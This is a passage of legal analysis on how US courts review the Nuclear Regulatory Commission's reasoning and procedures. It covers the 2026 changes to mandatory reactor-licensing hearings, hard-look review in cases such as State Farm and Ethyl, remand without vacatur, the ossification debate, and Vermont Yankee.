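The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defended the deletion by arguing that the Act does not list any findings that must come out of the hearing. It read *Calvert Cliffs* as requiring only that environmental issues receive the same treatment as safety issues. Since the hearing rules no longer called for safety findings, the Commission argued, they did not need to call for environmental ones either.

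The NRC also reworded the provisions on issuing licences to "fully sever" the findings from the mandatory hearing. Syfert's *10 C.F.R. § 53.1333* preserves the earlier text of one of these provisions, a construction-permit rule for newer designs. Under that text, the Commission could issue a permit only after holding a hearing and receiving the advisory committee's report, and only if it made the required findings. The new text keeps the findings but drops the references to the hearing and the report. The NRC explained why it removed the references to a hearing but gave no separate reason for removing the reference to the committee's report, although the Act provides for such reports independently.

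The argument is persuasive on the narrow question, because *Calvert Cliffs* did not prescribe a list of findings. But Wright also wrote that the agency must consider the environment at every important stage "beyond the staff's evaluation and recommendation". An uncontested case may no longer have such a stage. The NRC could reply that NEPA applies to the stages an agency already has and does not require it to create new ones.

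Under section 185(b) of the Act (OpenJurist, *42 USC 2235*), the NRC issues a combined licence "after holding a public hearing" and determining that there is reasonable assurance about the plant's construction and operation. A meeting held a month after docketing comes before the licence, but an opponent could argue that Congress expected the hearing to help the agency make that determination. The NRC would probably answer that the section only requires the hearing to come first.

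### What critics say, and what leaves the record

Published criticism has focused on the new form of the hearing, which the NRC announced in June. In *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, the Pennsylvania watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert correctly objects that the hearing now takes place before the safety review exists and produces no findings. The group also suggests that opponents can request a contested hearing once the review is complete, but the NRC may now announce that opportunity when it dockets the application, long before the review is complete.

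Three Mile Island Alert also calls it "fiction" that the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power ended with the AEC. Unlike the AEC, the NRC has no statutory duty to promote the industry. But in a press release on its achievements, the NRC (2025) said its purpose includes "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society". This gives the critics some support, because the NRC's case for changing the hearing relies partly on the end of the AEC's double role.

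Morgan Lewis, a law firm that represents the industry, sees a gain for the public in the overhaul. *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) points out that the public could not take part in the old hearings, and advises companies to expect more questions. The firm also reports that bills in both houses of Congress would abolish the mandatory hearing. Hearings for uranium enrichment plants remain formal for now, because the Act requires the NRC to hold them "on the record".

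At the end of the old hearing, the Commission or a board issued a written decision on the staff's review. That decision could also serve as the record of decision under NEPA, the document in which an agency states its choice and its reasons. Under the April rule, a decision by a board or the commissioners serves as the record of decision only after a contested hearing, or where only the commissioners have power to act. In other cases, the staff prepare the record of decision.

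The new hearing produces a transcript, written comments received over the following two weeks, and a staff summary. The policy statement in the Federal Register limits the summary's answers to what the staff knew at the time of the hearing. A court may learn from these documents what worried local people, but it will have to look in the safety evaluation and the environmental study to find out whether the staff later resolved those worries.

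The loss is limited, because the staff's report always contained most of the technical reasoning. In 2005 the Commission gave the staff "prime responsibility" for establishing the technical facts on uncontested matters. The change removes a second explanation, written by people who had not done the review. That explanation could help the NRC in court, because the Commission could notice where the staff had justified a conclusion too briefly and add the missing reasons before issuing the licence. Under the *Chenery* rule, the agency's lawyers cannot supply them afterwards.

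### Shorter reviews and fewer outside opinions

The April rule carries out part of Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025. The order required the NRC to set deadlines of at most 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and 12 months for a renewal. These deadlines leave the required findings unchanged but give the staff less time to support them. The NRC finished its review of TerraPower's Kemmerer application in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule, and attributed the time saved partly to a shorter advisory committee review.

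The order also told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already addressed when they authorised and tested a design. A 2026 NRC rule lets applicants cite such an authorisation as evidence that a commercial reactor's safety features work. The applicant must show how the earlier approval satisfies NRC regulations and address any changes to the design or site. Some of the underlying reasoning will then be in another agency's files. The NRC must still make the finding itself, so it would be wise to explain why the earlier tests support that finding and to put the relevant evidence in its own record.

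The advisory committee may also write less under the November 2026 rule narrowing its reviews. Newsroom America reports that the rule will take effect 75 days after publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless significant adverse comments arrive. The record for a repeat of a familiar design may then contain no detailed letter from the committee. A letter expressing doubts can matter a great deal, though a favourable one would add little to a good staff report. The committee put its doubts about the Lake Erie reactor in writing before construction began, and several of its members later testified at the hearings on the unions' challenge.

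## How do courts test an agency's reasons?

The APA does not define "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges developed the modern test in cases about a television licence, leaded petrol and car seat belts, and they now apply it to nuclear regulators too. They look mainly for gaps in the agency's reasons, such as an obvious alternative it never mentioned or a change of position it did not acknowledge.

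### A television licence and the "hard look"

Rival companies fought for 16 years over the right to broadcast on Channel 5 in Boston. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, first chose WHDH, which was owned by the publisher of a Boston newspaper. It then emerged that Robert Choate of WHDH had twice arranged lunch with the FCC's chairman while the application was pending. The FCC treated the lunches as an improper attempt at influence, so it gave WHDH a licence for only four months and let rivals compete for the next one. A hearing examiner recommended keeping WHDH because it had run the station well. In 1969 the FCC overruled him and chose a company that had no newspaper and whose owners would help run the station.

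Judge Leventhal (1970), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the agency's choice in *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*. He wrote that a court should intervene if it sees, "especially from a combination of danger signals", that an agency has not taken a "hard look" at the main problems. If the agency has taken a hard look, the judges must uphold its decision even if they would have decided differently. This case had several danger signals: someone had lobbied the chairman in private, the FCC had rejected its own examiner's conclusion, and its policy on renewals was changing.

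Leventhal therefore checked how the FCC had compared the applicants, and found that it had explained where and why it disagreed with the examiner. But the FCC's first decision could be read as making every broadcaster compete with newcomers on equal terms at each renewal, which might have been unlawful. When WHDH asked the FCC to reconsider, the agency explained that the company was a special case because it had operated mostly on temporary permission. The court accepted that explanation.

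In Leventhal's version, the agency takes the hard look and the court checks that it did. Lawyers later also used "hard look" for the court's own scrutiny. Syfert lists a 2025 airline case in which the D.C. Circuit still quoted Leventhal's opinion in explaining that judges only ensure that the agency gave "reasoned consideration to all the material facts and issues".

### Should judges learn the science?

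A judge cannot easily tell whether an agency has considered the material facts if those facts are technical. The judges of the D.C. Circuit disagreed about how to handle this problem in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Refiners then added lead to about 90% of American petrol to raise its octane rating. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA concluded that lead from exhausts posed a significant risk to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to cut the lead in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Ethyl and other companies argued that the Act required proof of actual harm.

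Such proof was hard to find because people also take in lead from food and old paint, and nobody can isolate the effect of one source. A survey of seven American cities had found no significant link between lead in the air and lead in residents' blood. The EPA gave this result little weight because diets differ between cities. It relied instead on comparisons within each metropolitan area, where diets were probably similar and city dwellers consistently had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. It also cited two experiments. In one, the blood lead of people who breathed leaded air in a chamber rose from 20 to 37 micrograms per 100 grams in four months. In the other, researchers put a tracer in a man's food and calculated that 28% of the lead in his blood came from the air, but they had results for only two people.

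A three-judge panel set the rule aside by two votes to one. The panel majority thought the EPA had made "clear errors of judgment" about the science. The full court then reinstated the rule by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, held that "endanger" covers a risk of harm. He went through the studies one at a time in two appendices, asking whether the EPA had a rational ground for accepting or discounting each.

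Chief Judge Bazelon voted with Wright but thought judges should not review the scientific evidence themselves. He called such review by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable, because judges with opposing views could each write a plausible but simplistic account of the same data. He thought courts would do more good by insisting on a procedure that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, though he accepted that a court might occasionally find a scientific decision irrational. He also complained that the EPA's record did not clearly show when each study had arrived and when the public could comment on it, and he would ordinarily have sent such a record back.

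Leventhal, who also voted with Wright, took this as a proposal to give up reviewing the substance of technical decisions. He said judges could not do so because Congress gives agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts will check how they use them. Judges learn enough technology to decide patent cases, he argued, and they could learn enough here to follow the agency's argument. He thought they should exercise restraint by checking only whether the agency's answer was irrational, without settling the scientific question themselves.

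The panel's decision is good evidence for Bazelon's position, since two judges had replaced the EPA's reading of the data with their own. But procedure alone would not have shown whether the EPA had a sound reason to discount the seven-city survey or had ignored an inconvenient result, because finding that out required reading the survey. Two years later, *Vermont Yankee* barred courts from imposing their own procedures on agencies, which ruled out much of Bazelon's approach and left Leventhal's as the main alternative.

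### Four ways to fail

The test that courts now quote most often comes from a Supreme Court case about car safety. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to fit restraints that work without action by the passenger. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic seat belts, which attach to the door and close around the passenger. NHTSA estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

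NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned automatic belts for about 99%, and most of those belts could easily be detached and left that way. Under a new administration, the agency decided that it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit. It withdrew the whole requirement, which would have cost about $1 billion, and insurance companies sued.

Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, listed four failures that would normally make a rule arbitrary, any one of which is enough. An agency fails if it

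- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it;
- reaches a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

NHTSA did not rely on a forbidden factor. The Department of Transportation had reopened the rule partly because the car industry was in financial trouble, but the statute required standards to be "reasonable" and "practicable", so the agency could consider cost. White still reminded the agency that Congress had made safety the most important factor. If NHTSA had withdrawn the rule just to improve the carmakers' profits, it would probably have failed this test.

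NHTSA clearly overlooked an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. It did not discuss that option in its explanation. The industry's lawyers offered reasons against it in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under *Chenery* those came too late. All nine justices agreed on this point. White added that an agency need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss airbags because the existing rule already allowed them.

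Parts of NHTSA's explanation about seat belts ran counter to its own evidence. It rejected belts that cannot be detached because passengers might fear being trapped after a crash. Yet in 1978 it had approved such a belt from General Motors after finding that people could get out easily. It also predicted that the public would dislike these belts as much as an earlier device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. It gave no reason for this prediction, even though the belts did not interfere with driving.

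The evidence on detachable belts was less clear. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA replied that the surveyed cars also had the device that prevented starting, and that their buyers were not typical. The Court left that judgement to the agency. But NHTSA had not considered that a driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore belts at least sometimes, so many of them might reattach an automatic belt and leave it in place.

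White did not find the withdrawal so implausible that no expert could support it. NHTSA's decision might have failed on that ground too if the agency had claimed that airbags do not work after concluding in its own analysis that the technology was sound. White accepted that an agency may withdraw a safety rule because it is seriously uncertain whether the rule will work. But the agency cannot just recite "substantial uncertainty". It must explain what the available evidence shows and, usually, why it should withdraw the rule before looking for more evidence.

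Four justices thought NHTSA had adequately explained its decision on detachable belts. Justice Rehnquist, writing for them, linked the change to the election of a new president and thought a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently. The majority did not forbid that, but it required an explanation based on the record.

The decision matters for safety regulation because the Court applied the same test to withdrawing a rule as to adopting one, rejecting the industry's argument that withdrawals should be reviewed more leniently. On remand, the department issued a replacement rule. Reviewing that rule in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company* in 1986, Judge Starr noted that it required carmakers to phase in automatic restraints.

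### Answering objections

An agency often learns about an important aspect of the problem from someone who objects to its proposal. The APA does not expressly require agencies to answer comments, but they must respond to all significant ones, a duty the D.C. Bar credits mainly to Leventhal. A comment is significant if, assuming it is correct, it would cast doubt on the rule or call for a change in it. The agency can answer other comments briefly or not at all.

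The Supreme Court enforced this duty strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had proposed a single plan for 23 states to limit the pollution that drifts from them into neighbouring states. It set the required controls at the point beyond which further spending would remove little more pollution. Some commenters warned that this point might move if states dropped out. Courts then blocked the EPA from imposing the plan on 12 of the states, which accounted for more than 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address. The EPA said the plan would stay in force for the other states, but did not explain why the same controls would still make sense.

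The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan while the lawsuit continued, because the EPA had probably failed to answer an important objection. Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the EPA had based its limits on nationwide data about the cost of each industry's controls, so the number of states probably made no difference. She also doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly. Her account of the method is persuasive, but the EPA had not given that answer when it responded to the comments. A paragraph of explanation might have prevented the suspension, which was a preliminary order and not a final judgment on the plan.

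### Changing position

An agency's reasons can also fail review when it reverses an earlier decision. Leventhal warned in *Greater Boston* that an agency that departs from its precedents without discussion may cross from the "tolerably terse to the intolerably mute". *State Farm* later required agencies to give a reasoned analysis when they changed course, but did not settle whether the new policy had to be better than the old one.

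The Supreme Court answered that question in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the FCC had not punished broadcasters for a single swear word. It then changed its policy and found that Fox had broken the rules when celebrities swore during two live awards shows. A court of appeals thought the FCC had not justified the change, but the Supreme Court reversed, five to four.

Justice Scalia wrote that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy. It must also give good reasons for the new policy and believe it to be better, but it need not persuade a court that it is better. The agency must explain more fully when the new policy depends on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have relied heavily on the old policy. Justice Breyer, in dissent, wanted the agency to explain in every case why it had changed its mind, not merely why the new policy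 was reasonable.

A safety regulator will often be in the first of these situations. If it once required a backup pump because it found that the main pump failed too often, it cannot drop the requirement just because backup pumps are expensive. It has to explain what it has since learned about the main pump.

### The zone of reasonableness

An agency does not need strong data for every step of its reasoning, as *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) shows. In 2017 the FCC relaxed its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasting stations one company could own in the same area. It predicted that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities, but it had little evidence, although it had repeatedly asked the public for more. A court of appeals rejected the decision because the data were poor.

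The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an agency's decision must fall within a "zone of reasonableness" and that the agency must have reasonably considered the issues and explained its choice. The APA does not generally require agencies to do their own studies. The FCC had acknowledged the gaps in the data and made a prediction from the data it had. The challengers had offered little evidence against the prediction.

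The FCC therefore won despite weak evidence, which it had discussed openly, while the EPA lost in *Ohio* because it did not answer an objection. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler, 2021) similarly describes hard-look review as a check on how an agency reached and explained its decision, which leaves the agency free to choose between competing scientific arguments. Scholars disagree about how strict the check is in practice. Gersen and Vermeule, whom Adler cites, think *State Farm* is unusual because the Supreme Court usually defers to agencies. Adler replies that the courts of appeals, which hear most of the cases, do not seem to follow that pattern.

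### What happens to a flawed decision

When a court finds an agency's reasons inadequate, it must decide whether the decision stays in force while the agency corrects them. The leading case, *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), concerned the NRC's fees. Congress had told the agency to recover its whole budget from the companies and institutions it regulates and, in Judge Williams's words, to divide the cost "fairly and equitably". The NRC exempted non-profit universities from annual fees, partly because they could not pass the cost on to customers. Allied-Signal, a uranium processor, argued that it could not pass on the cost either.

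The D.C. Circuit held that the law did not require the NRC to protect every such company, but that the agency had not explained why it protected only universities. It also faulted how the NRC divided the cost of its work on low-level radioactive waste. The court nevertheless left the fees in force. It explained that whether to vacate a decision depends on how serious the flaw is, and so how likely it is that the agency chose wrongly, and on how much disruption it would cause to cancel a decision that the agency may later restore. The NRC might well find a good justification for the fees. If the court vacated them, the agency would have to refund them and might never be able to collect them again.

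The repair did not help Allied-Signal as it had hoped. *Final Notice of Rulemaking* (Scroggins, 1993), which the NRC's deputy chief financial officer circulated that July, set out the agency's response. The NRC admitted that it had lacked data showing that universities could not pass on their fees. It would not assess the question for nearly 7,000 licence holders, because that would mean auditing their businesses. Instead of exempting Allied-Signal, it ended the exemption for universities, backdated to 1991.

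The court had suggested a better argument for the exemption, that nuclear education benefits society far beyond what students pay for it. The NRC asked for comments on this argument, but none of the more than 500 it received discussed the argument in any detail, so the agency concluded that its record could not support the exemption. The universities then asked the NRC to reconsider and supplied the missing argument, and in 1994 the agency restored the exemption. As in the second *Chenery* case, the agency reached its original result after a remand and explained it better, but here it had first withdrawn the exemption.

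Courts had treated nuclear licences in the same way before *Allied-Signal*. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Potomac Alliance v. NRC* describes how the D.C. Circuit found fault with a licence amendment that let a plant store more used fuel, but left it in force. The judges warned that they might stop doing so if the NRC did not finish a general rule on long-term storage by 30 June 1983. In 1991 the court also left the operating licences of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in force while the NRC explained a ruling about an emergency exercise.

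Some judges think this practice is unlawful. Judge Randolph of the D.C. Circuit pointed out in 1994 that the APA tells courts to "set aside" arbitrary decisions, not to leave them in place. Leaving a decision in force also gives the agency little reason to hurry, though a deadline like the one in *Potomac Alliance* helps. For a reactor licence, the two parts of the *Allied-Signal* test may also conflict, because a gap in the safety reasoning raises serious doubt about the licence, but shutting a working plant is very disruptive.

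### Does this review make agencies slow and timid?

McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that making rules had become so laborious that agencies were avoiding it. Officials who fear hard look review write defensively and collect more evidence than they need. They hesitate to revise old rules, and they put their policies into informal guidance that is harder to challenge. This argument is known as the ossification thesis. McGarity blamed Congress and White House review as well as the courts.

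The best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). McGarity and Wagner, in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, cite a 1990 history by Mashaw and Harfst, who found that the agency had largely stopped making general safety rules and turned to recalls of defective cars. Mashaw and Harfst gave judges much of the blame. But the courts' effect on NHTSA is hard to isolate, because its restraint standard went through about 60 official notices as successive secretaries of transportation reversed one another and Congress banned one of the devices. McGarity and Wagner examined 30 years of challenges to the EPA's computer models and found that courts usually tolerate imperfect models if the agency explains the simplifications. They treat decisions in which judges second-guess policy as outliers.

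The lead rule shows that courts can hurry an agency as well as delay it. The EPA spent nearly three years on the rule, publishing three reports on the health evidence and a 10,000-word explanation. The litigation then took more than two years. But the EPA finished the rule when it did because the D.C. Circuit, in another lawsuit, had ordered it to decide within 30 days. Judge MacKinnon, who dissented in *Ethyl*, blamed that order for what he considered a hasty and flawed rule.

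Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, followed rules and individual decisions that federal courts of appeals had sent back to agencies, and found that challengers eventually won major changes in about 40% of the cases. Remand is therefore often more than a formality. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, looked only at rules that the D.C. Circuit had found arbitrary between 1985 and 1995, and concluded that agencies still achieved their policy goals about 80% of the time. The two figures are compatible, because an agency can make a major concession and still get most of what it wanted.

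Yackee and Yackee tested the claim about delay more directly in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). They studied how many rules the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, and how long it took to issue them. If hard-look review had ossified the process, the department should have issued fewer rules, more slowly, after courts became stricter in the 1970s. They found mixed and relatively weak evidence for this. In a 2010 study of rules from many agencies, they had found that agencies could still issue large numbers of rules fairly quickly.

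Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most of the Interior Department's rules are routine and attract little opposition. He argued that delay affects the small number of expensive, disputed rules that companies are likely to fight in court, so an average over thousands of minor rules will not show it. This is a serious weakness in the study he was answering if it is used to judge how courts affect a safety regulator, whose major rules are usually disputed.

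Later work suggests that some delay is deliberate. Potter (2019), in *Bending the Rules*, found that officials speed up or slow down their rules depending on how friendly they expect Congress, the White House and the courts to be. A slow rule therefore does not always mean that officials were struggling to justify it. Timidity is even harder to measure, because researchers who study published rules cannot count the ones an agency was too cautious to propose.

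## Can a court demand more procedure than the statute does?

Federal judges can make an agency follow the procedures that the Constitution, a statute or the agency's own regulations require. Since the Supreme Court decided *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), they have had almost no power to demand more, even when they find the agency's reasons thin and think it would have learned more, and given better reasons, after a different kind of hearing.

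### A two-day hearing on nuclear waste

The rule at issue, which the AEC had proposed in November 1972, covered reprocessing used fuel and disposing of the waste. The Vermont Yankee plant would produce well over 100 pounds of radioactive waste a year, some of which would stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. An AEC staff report, the *Environmental Survey of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, found the environmental effects slight. The AEC therefore offered a simpler alternative to its table of fixed values, requiring no figures for these effects in a reactor's cost-benefit analysis.

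The AEC went beyond the notice and comment that the APA requires for such a rule. It released the survey and its background documents in advance, received written comments from more than 40 people and organisations, and held a hearing on 1 and 2 February 1973. Board members questioned the speakers, and the record stayed open for another 30 days. But the AEC did not let opponents cross-examine its staff or use discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and answers from the other. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) took part in a coalition of 79 groups and individuals.

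Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's waste division, supplied nearly everything in the hearing record on disposing of the most radioactive waste. In a statement of about 20 pages, he described storage plans in general terms and expressed confidence in them, with little supporting data. In April 1974 the AEC adopted the table and called its record an "adequate data base". It did not apply the table to Vermont Yankee or other plants whose environmental reviews were already well advanced, because it considered the effects too small to matter.

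### Bazelon and Tamm

The D.C. Circuit overturned the rule in 1976. Chief Judge Bazelon wrote the opinion. In *Ethyl*, he had preferred to check an agency's procedures rather than its science. He conceded that a court should not normally prescribe how an agency holds its hearings, but he thought judges could ask whether the public had had "genuine opportunities to participate in a meaningful way". He found that nobody had been able to probe Pittman's assurances. He listed measures that might have helped, including limited cross-examination, document discovery, outside advisory committees and money for opponents to do their own research. He did not order the agency to use any particular one.

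Judge Tamm agreed that the rule could not stand, though for a different reason. He thought the AEC had already given the public all the participation that the APA required, but had not explained how Pittman and the staff reached their conclusions. He would have sent the rule back for the missing explanation alone.

The agency could have satisfied Tamm by publishing the calculations behind Pittman's statement. Under Bazelon's approach, it had to guess which procedural devices the court would consider sufficient, and it might learn only after another lawsuit that it had guessed wrong.

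At the Supreme Court, the parties disagreed about what Bazelon had decided. NRDC told the justices that he had merely found the record inadequate. Yet soon after his ruling, NRDC had sent the NRC, which had replaced the AEC, more than 13 pages of procedures that it said the ruling required. In the government's brief, the United States took one view of the opinion and the NRC took the other. Justice Rehnquist admitted that the matter was "not entirely free from doubt", but concluded that Bazelon had struck down the rule mainly because he found the procedures inadequate.

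### The Supreme Court's argument

Rehnquist wrote for all seven justices who took part. He began with the history of the APA, which Congress passed in 1946 to settle a long political fight over agency power. He read its rulemaking section as the most procedure that Congress was willing to let courts impose, though agencies could choose to add more.

NRDC replied that the section set only a minimum, which courts could raise for complex or important questions. The committee reports from 1945 and 1946 gave this argument some support, since they called the requirements a "minimum" and said that matters of great import should naturally get more elaborate procedures. But the Senate report described the extra procedures as steps *agencies* might choose to take. Rehnquist's reading fits that passage better, although the report did not expressly forbid courts to intervene.

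He then predicted that if courts could demand the best procedure for each case, every agency would hold a full trial to protect itself, because it could not know in advance what a court would consider best. Agencies would then stop using the quicker way of making rules that Congress had created.

The NRC's conduct supports only half of this prediction. When it reopened the fuel-cycle rulemaking after Bazelon's decision, it kept its original procedures instead of holding a trial, and added only a way for participants to suggest questions for the hearing board to ask witnesses. NRDC promptly attacked the new hearing as a repeat of the old one. An agency facing Bazelon's test evidently would not always resort to a trial, but it could not tell how much procedure was enough.

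Rehnquist also objected to judging the hearing in hindsight. Bazelon had looked at the finished record, found it weak and inferred that the hearing had been badly designed, but the AEC had to design the hearing before it knew what anyone would say. The AEC had also pointed out that those who wanted a trial never said what facts it would have brought out.

In his last step, which he thought perhaps the most important, Rehnquist rejected Bazelon's assumption that more procedure would produce a better record. An agency making an ordinary rule need not hold a hearing, and it may rely on studies, comments and its staff's work. Whether that material supports the rule therefore does not depend directly on whether anyone cross-examined a witness. A court should judge the agency's stated reasons against the material it had, as *Chenery* and *Camp v. Pitts* require, and send the decision back if the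 material is not good enough. The agency should then normally choose how to gather what is missing.

This is a strong answer to Bazelon's assumption, but it makes the ruling less restrictive than it looks. An agency that expects judges to search its record for gaps has good reason to publish its data, invite criticism and answer it in detail, even without a court order. Judges could no longer require a hearing, but they could still reject a rule whose record lacked the information a hearing might have produced.

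NRDC also argued that NEPA justified extra procedure because the rule dealt with environmental effects. The Court held that NEPA imposes only the procedures stated in its text.

### What the Court left open

Rehnquist left room for exceptions. When an agency makes a rule that affects very few people, each for individual reasons, due process may entitle them to more procedure. He left open whether a court could also step in when an agency makes a "totally unjustified departure" from long-settled practice. NRDC cited three earlier rulemakings in which it said the AEC had allowed cross-examination. The Court considered them unusual because the agency had made many other rules without it.

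He also mentioned "extremely compelling circumstances" without giving an example, and the Supreme Court has not since found a case that qualifies. A rule about waste that must be isolated for longer than recorded history did not qualify, so it seems unlikely that a rule on any other technical subject would.

The justices sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the fuel-cycle rule was reasonable. That court could still agree with Tamm that the record was too thin. The dispute over the rule's substance returned to the Supreme Court in 1983.

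### Energy conservation and an unclear report

The companion case, *Aeschliman*, concerned a construction permit that the AEC had granted after a full trial-type hearing. In January 1969 Consumers Power applied to build two reactors at Midland, Michigan. Saginaw, an alliance that included environmental groups and the car workers' union, opposed the permit, as did six local residents, among them Nelson Aeschliman.

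Saginaw submitted 119 environmental objections, and 17 of them were later said to raise energy conservation, the possibility that people might use less electricity and not need the plant. Saginaw did not attend the environmental hearings in May and June 1972, and it told the board that it had not searched the record for evidence. The board accepted the company's forecast of ordinary demand and said it was not its role to decide which uses of electricity were proper. Nobody had offered evidence that the company's advertising had inflated demand, so the board did not consider that question.

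In 1973, after the hearings had closed, federal guidelines first listed conservation as an alternative that agencies should study. Saginaw asked the AEC to reopen the case. The agency refused, saying that anyone raising such a new idea had to present enough to make "reasonable minds" inquire further. The D.C. Circuit thought this put too heavy a burden on the public. It held that once a comment drew attention to an alternative, the agency had to investigate for itself whether the idea deserved study and explain any refusal to study it.

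The Supreme Court reversed. It held that agencies need to study only feasible alternatives, and that judges must assess the study by what was known when the agency made it. Before the oil shortages of 1973, few people in government had taken conservation seriously. The Court also held that opponents had to tell the agency clearly what was wrong. They could not mention a problem obscurely and then have the permit cancelled because the agency had missed it.

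That is in tension with *Calvert Cliffs*, where Judge Wright refused to let the agency act as an umpire. The board in Midland did accept a duty to weigh the environmental effects independently, so the two decisions can be reconciled. But after *Aeschliman*, an opponent who wants a court to enforce that duty has to give the agency specific objections and some reason to believe them.

The other issue in the case was a report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The report discussed several problems at Midland, mentioned "other problems" common to large reactors that the committee had described in earlier reports, and said that the company could resolve them all during construction. Saginaw sent the committee more than 300 written questions and tried to question its chairman under oath, but the board refused to allow this questioning. The D.C. Circuit agreed that questioning the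 members was the wrong method, but held that the board should have returned the report on its own initiative for an explanation that a layman could understand.

Rehnquist found nothing in the statutes to justify this. The committee's main purpose was to give the agency technical advice, and informing the public was secondary. The earlier reports were on file in a public reading room, and no member of the public had asked the board to send the report back. He wrote that canceling a permit over this after years of review "borders on the Kafkaesque". He was probably right about the law, but the public had little chance of understanding the warning. A local resident would have had to know which earlier reports to request, then work out which of their problems applied to Midland.

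Rehnquist ended by saying that Congress had decided to try nuclear power, and that judges could not reopen that choice while claiming to review a permit. He acknowledged that Congress's choice might prove wrong. Consumers Power abandoned the nearly finished Midland reactors in 1984, after years of cost overruns and the discovery that buildings were sinking into badly compacted soil, problems that had little to do with energy conservation or the committee's report.

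### Did the ruling settle anything?

Three professors debated the decision in the *Harvard Law Review* that year. Stewart (1978), in *Vermont Yankee and the Evolution of Administrative Procedure*, defended the lower courts' approach. Agencies in the 1970s were writing kinds of health and environmental rules that Congress had hardly imagined in 1946, and judges had adapted an old statute to them. Byse (1978), in a reply subtitled *A Somewhat Different View*, thought Congress and the agencies should do any adapting.

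In *Vermont Yankee and the Courts' Role in the Nuclear Energy Controversy*, Breyer (1978), who later joined the Supreme Court, was more interested in the effect on energy policy. He pointed out that a utility that cannot build a reactor may burn coal instead, which might well harm more people. Judges see only the reactor's risks because nobody brings them a case about the coal plant. This is a good reason for caution about delay, though it depends on what the utility would build instead. It applies equally to delay caused by judges who demand better reasons.

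Scalia (1978), then a professor, agreed that the D.C. Circuit had ignored earlier Supreme Court rulings. But in *Vermont Yankee: The APA, the D.C. Circuit, and the Supreme Court*, he doubted that the APA's 1946 compromise still made sense now that agencies relied so much more on rulemaking. He preferred that Congress choose procedures for each agency separately. Davis (1980) attacked the Supreme Court's decision more directly in *Administrative Common Law and the Vermont Yankee Opinion*. He argued that courts had always created much of administrative law, and that the APA expressly preserved requirements "otherwise recognized by law".

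Davis proved partly right, because courts kept several requirements that are hard to find in the APA's text. Beermann and Lawson (2007) argue in *Reprocessing Vermont Yankee* that three of these are inconsistent with the decision. Courts had restricted private contacts between officials and outsiders during ordinary rulemaking, disqualified officials who had already made up their minds about a rule, and expanded the notice requirement so that agencies had to publish the technical studies behind a proposal in time for people to criticise them.

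The dispute over disclosing technical studies matters most for a safety regulator. Defenders of the disclosure requirement say that it adds nothing to the statute, because people cannot meaningfully comment on a proposal if the agency hides the evidence for it. Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, disagreed in a 2008 case in which the Federal Communications Commission had blacked out parts of its staff's studies on radio interference. He thought the requirement conflicted with the text of the APA. His colleagues enforced it anyway, and it remains the law in the D.C. Circuit. Pittman's missing data would probably cause the AEC trouble under this requirement today, even if no one mentioned cross-examination.

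The Supreme Court has continued to apply *Vermont Yankee* when a lower court adds a procedure that has no plausible basis in the statutory text. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corporation* (1990), it extended the rule from rulemaking to informal decisions about single cases. A court of appeals had held that a federal pension agency should have shown a steel company the material it was considering and let the company respond, but no statute required this. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Court struck down a D.C. Circuit doctrine that made agencies invite comments before changing how they interpreted their own regulations, because the APA exempts such interpretations from the comment requirement.

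### Fewer trial rights at the NRC

Reactor licensing tests the limits of *Vermont Yankee* because section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing if anyone whose interests a licensing decision may affect asks for one. For about 45 years, the agency had treated this as a right to a formal hearing on the record. But in July 1999, according to an NRC staff paper, the Commission asked for a proposal to keep trial-type procedures only for enforcement cases and uranium enrichment plants.

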